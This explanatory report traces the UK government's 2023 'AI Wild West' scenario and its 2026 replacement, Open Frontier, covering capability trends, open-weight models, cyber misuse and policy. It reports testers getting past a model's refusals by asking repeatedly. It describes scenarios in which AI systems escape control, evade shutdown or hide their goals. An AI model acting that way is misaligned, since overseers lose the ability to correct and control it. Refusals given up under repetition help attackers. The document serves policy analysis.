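Some criticism concerned government policy more than the scenarios. The Institute for Government (2023), a think tank, contrasted the UK's international activity on future AI risks with its light-touch approach to regulation at home, and quoted Sunak's statement that the UK would not "rush to regulate". This makes the policy-off rule look less artificial, because a "Wild West" with no new British laws was less far-fetched in 2023 if the government was in no hurry to pass any.

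The scenarios seem to have had a better reception within government. In 2026, GO-Science wrote that departments had used them widely and still regularly asked for them. This is the office's assessment of its own work, and it covers all five scenarios, so it does not show how often officials tested a policy against the "Wild West".

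## What had happened by late 2026, and how the government rewrote the scenario

By late 2026, AI was more capable than the "Wild West" scenario had assumed for 2030. A few American companies still led the field, but anyone could download models only a few months behind theirs, many of them Chinese. States had also begun to use AI for espionage. In June 2026, GO-Science replaced the "Wild West" with a new scenario called Open Frontier.

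### Capability went well past "moderate"

The "Wild West" scenario assumed moderate improvement, mainly in generative AI. The bigger change since 2023 has been in agents, which plan a task and carry it out over many steps. GO-Science cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that compares AI systems with human experts on software tasks of different lengths. The length of task that leading models could complete with a success rate of about 50% rose from around 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. GO-Science cautions that this measures software work at partial reliability, and that models may do worse on other kinds of work.

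The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests leading models, found similar growth in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%. In 2025, AISI also tested the first model that could do cyber-security tasks that usually require ten years of experience. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

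The "Wild West" scenario's capability score of 3 therefore already looks too low, four years before the scenario is set. Faster progress makes its crime wave easier to imagine, because criminals can use better models too. But it weakens the scenario's account of the market, since GO-Science's experts had expected smaller developers to catch up when progress slowed.

### A concentrated frontier with open models close behind

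The leading companies kept their lead. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. According to GO-Science, Nvidia has 92% of the market for graphics processors, which developers use to train and run AI.

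Open-weight models nevertheless stayed only months behind closed ones. The usual measure of the gap is how much earlier a closed model reached the same score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI had found that the gap had averaged four months since the start of the year.

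Other estimates are larger. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of six to seven months for cyber-security in October. These estimates use different tests and models, so they cannot show whether the gap is steadily closing. It could also widen. Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output.

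A few months matter a great deal to a laboratory racing its rivals, but GO-Science considers a three-month gap "almost nothing" for the spread of AI through society. Such a gap presumably makes little difference to fraudsters either.

The market does look diverse behind the frontier, though the "Wild West" scenario placed this variety at the frontier itself. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasted three American leaders with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Some of these developers are small by industry standards. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, yet CAISI thought its GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace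 where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the ranking is weaker evidence of what ordinary users choose.

### Misuse: strong evidence on hacking, less on fraud

Some of the clearest cases of misuse by states come from the AI company Anthropic's own investigations. GO-Science cites two reports that the company published in 2025. One described a Chinese espionage campaign in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and the other North Korean operatives who used AI to get jobs fraudulently at large American companies.

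The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, which accompanied the 2023 scenarios, called it "unlikely" that AI would fully automate hacking by 2025. On the government's scale, that word means a probability of 25 to 35%. The Chinese espionage campaign nearly contradicted this forecast, but people still did part of the work.

In both cases the offenders used Anthropic's models, which run on servers the company controls, so Anthropic could detect the abuse and close accounts. No company can monitor a downloaded model on a criminal's own computer, so published cases probably overstate the share of misuse that involves closed models.

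Tests give some idea of what a criminal could do with a downloaded model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open and closed models for most of 2025.

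Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but it complied after they asked again a few times. A full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. The networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show how an attack on a well-protected bank would go.

Fixes for security flaws in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

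Defenders can use the same models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The article also quotes a critic who thinks this is overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can. The critic's view is close to the "Wild West" assumption that ordinary institutions fall behind.

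These cases and tests concern hacking and espionage far more than the everyday fraud at the centre of the "Wild West" scenario. Total fraud figures would not show whether that part of the scenario had come true, because fraud was common before generative AI and can rise for many other reasons. Victims also may not know whether a caller cloned a relative's voice. A fair test would track both the number of cases in which investigators had established that criminals used AI and the share of reports that the police were unable to pursue. If both rose together, this would support GO-Science's picture of overwhelmed authorities.

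### Rules that the scenario leaves out

Because the scenario is policy-off, it also omits British measures that took effect after 2023. The Online Safety Act, which became law the day after ministers released their discussion paper, requires platforms to act against illegal content, including fraud. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to refund many victims tricked into sending money to criminals, which gives banks a direct reason to stop scams. Both measures apply whichever AI model the criminal uses, even if its developer is abroad or unknown.

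Rules aimed at the models themselves have a larger gap. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models, but The Next Web reported that it did not cover open ones. The US government has also encouraged companies to release more open-weight models.

The scenario's expectation of weak global cooperation has proved fairly accurate. GO-Science describes international governance of AI as increasingly fragmented. At the 2025 global AI summit, only the UK and the United States refused to sign the joint declaration, less than two years after the UK had hosted the Bletchley summit.

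### Which of the 2025 turning points happened

Of the three 2025 events that lead to the "Wild West" in GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, the worldwide marketing of AI products from authoritarian states clearly happened. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a system that had cost far less to train than its Western competitors. Later that year, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in global use of Chinese models. It also found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security, so they were less competitive than in the scenario. That evidence is global, whereas the event in the scenario included growing use in the UK.

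The scenario also expected the foreign products to be commercial services that could spy on their users. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, so a British company can run one on its own computers without sending data to the developer. This removes the simplest route for espionage. Open weights do not protect people who use a Chinese company's app, or fix the security weaknesses and censorship that CAISI found in DeepSeek's models.

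It is harder to say whether capable criminal plug-ins for phishing and identity theft appeared on the dark web in 2025. AISI got past refusals easily, which suggests that by 2026 criminals could do a good deal with an ordinary open-weight model and might not need a special plug-in. But AISI's tests of model capabilities are poor evidence of what criminals were selling a year earlier.

The remaining turning point concerns new social and shopping platforms with weak moderation, so tests of models cannot show whether it has been reached. GO-Science's wording also makes it hard to judge. The launch of a badly moderated platform would not be enough, because new platforms would have to make scams even easier than those of the early 2020s did.

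### Why GO-Science wrote a new set

GO-Science developed the new scenarios with AISI and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and published them on 15 June 2026. It gave three reasons for the rewrite: AI had become much more capable, investment and use had grown, and geopolitics had changed. ChatGPT's weekly users, for example, rose from roughly 200 million in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. DeepSeek's success had ended America's uncontested lead, and American policy had moved from safety towards growth.

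GO-Science kept its method but rewrote all the narratives and the evidence behind them. There are now six critical uncertainties: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation. Labour displacement used to be part of "use", but GO-Science separated it so that the score for how widely people use AI would not also reflect the effect on jobs. It also moved constraints such as computing power and data from access to capability.

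An annex to the update matches the new scenarios with the old ones:

| 2026 scenario | Closest 2023 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | AI remains useful and widespread even though progress slows |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | More on the benefits of open models; progress slows |
| Augmented Growth | None (replaces Unpredictable Advanced AI) | AI becomes safer and the economy booms |
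| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Much higher adoption |
| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, with themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI | Much lower safety, as the leading system hides its goals |

### From "Wild West" to Open Frontier

In Open Frontier, AI keeps improving quickly until 2028, when geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce. The best closed systems need a lot of computing power, so businesses turn to open-weight models that are cheaper to run and good enough for most work. The leading companies lose value and the wider market falls with them. By 2030, American, European and Chinese suppliers compete on fairly equal terms, and Chinese systems are the default outside the United States and Europe.

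| | AI "Wild West" (2023) | Open Frontier (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3: moderate progress, mainly in generative AI | 1: AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at cyber-security, but struggles with open-ended work |
| Access | 5: big laboratories, start-ups and open-source developers compete | 5: open-weight models come close to closed ones |
| Safety or security | 2: fraud, impersonation and espionage overwhelm the authorities | 2: attackers generally outpace defenders, and some AI systems escape control |
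| Use or adoption | 3: intensive for some, while others are wary | 3: deep in digital industries, slower elsewhere |
| Labour displacement | No separate score; new digital industries make up for some lost jobs | 3: exposed industries lay off junior staff and some managers |
| Global cooperation | 2: blocs disagree about values and spying | 2: the world divides into American and Chinese spheres |

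Both scenarios involve wide access to AI, misuse that outpaces defence, and weak cooperation between countries, but the harms are quite different. The "Wild West" is mostly about people who use AI to commit large numbers of familiar crimes. In Open Frontier, states and criminal groups use AI to automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks. When GO-Science wrote Open Frontier, it already saw early signs that models might soon handle software tasks of that length.

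Open Frontier also includes occasional accidents in which AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources, coordinate many copies of themselves and evade attempts to shut them down. No AI system does this in the "Wild West". Better policing of fraudsters would do nothing about these accidents, so a department that used the old scenario to plan for crime could not reuse its plan unchanged for the new one.

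China's role is different too. In the "Wild West", the worry is that authoritarian states might use the AI they produce to spy. In Open Frontier, whole regions depend on Chinese systems, China sets the standards in practice, and Western rules have little influence on the companies that make those systems. Even if Britain kept the systems out of its own public services, it would still have to deal with attackers and trading partners who use them.

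The AI in Open Frontier is much stronger than the AI in the "Wild West", even though its capability score is 1 rather than 3, because GO-Science reset the scale. A 1 now means systems "substantially more capable than those available today" (June 2026). GO-Science's annex could mislead readers by saying that it "lowered" the score, although it explains that it did so to represent a slowdown. The other scores are not strictly comparable either, because the headings now cover different things.

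### What the new set does better, and what it lacks

The update treats openness more fairly than the 2023 scenarios did. In Open Frontier, outsiders can examine open models thoroughly, which helps make them behave as intended, but attackers can also remove their safeguards. Cheap models help businesses and make countries less dependent on American suppliers.

Slow Burn is also a useful comparison with Open Frontier because it has the same capability score but scores 4 for security. Defenders in Slow Burn use AI to find and fix flaws, and they generally keep pace with attackers. The 2023 set had no pair of scenarios with equal capability but different security. Officials can now ask what would have to happen for Britain to end up with Slow Burn's defences. Access and adoption are also lower in Slow Burn, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of better defence.

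The scenarios' most important omission is a world with continued fast AI progress, open-weight models close to the frontier and weak security. Open Frontier has open models and weak security, but only after AI progress slows. In Augmented Growth, progress continues and open models partly catch up, but security gets the top score. In Transformation Economy, open-weight models trail the frontier by about 18 months, and in Take-Off the notable developers have stopped releasing them.

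This omission matters because late 2026 looked rather like the scenario GO-Science left out. It notes in its evidence chapter that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed "despite rapid recent progress". It may have expected closed models to pull ahead again before 2030, which is plausible given the cost of training. But officials who want to plan for the gap staying narrow will have to combine Open Frontier with one of the faster scenarios themselves.

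### Use in government and reactions

GO-Science's claim that departments used the 2023 scenarios widely is hard to check. Neither the update's introduction nor the foreword by Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, names a department or a policy that changed as a result.

McLean wants the new set to become a shared baseline for planning across government. The update also recommends "backcasting", in which officials choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. GO-Science encourages departments to write more specific versions for their own areas. A fraud team would probably need its own, because Open Frontier concentrates on cyber-attacks and the old scenario's detail about scams and stolen identities is still useful.

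Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a news report for civil servants, summarised the new scenarios without criticising them. It accurately described Open Frontier as a mixture of economic opportunity and widespread malicious use, but did not mention that the scenario had replaced the "Wild West". It also listed the five critical uncertainties of 2023 as if they were the current ones, and so left out labour displacement.
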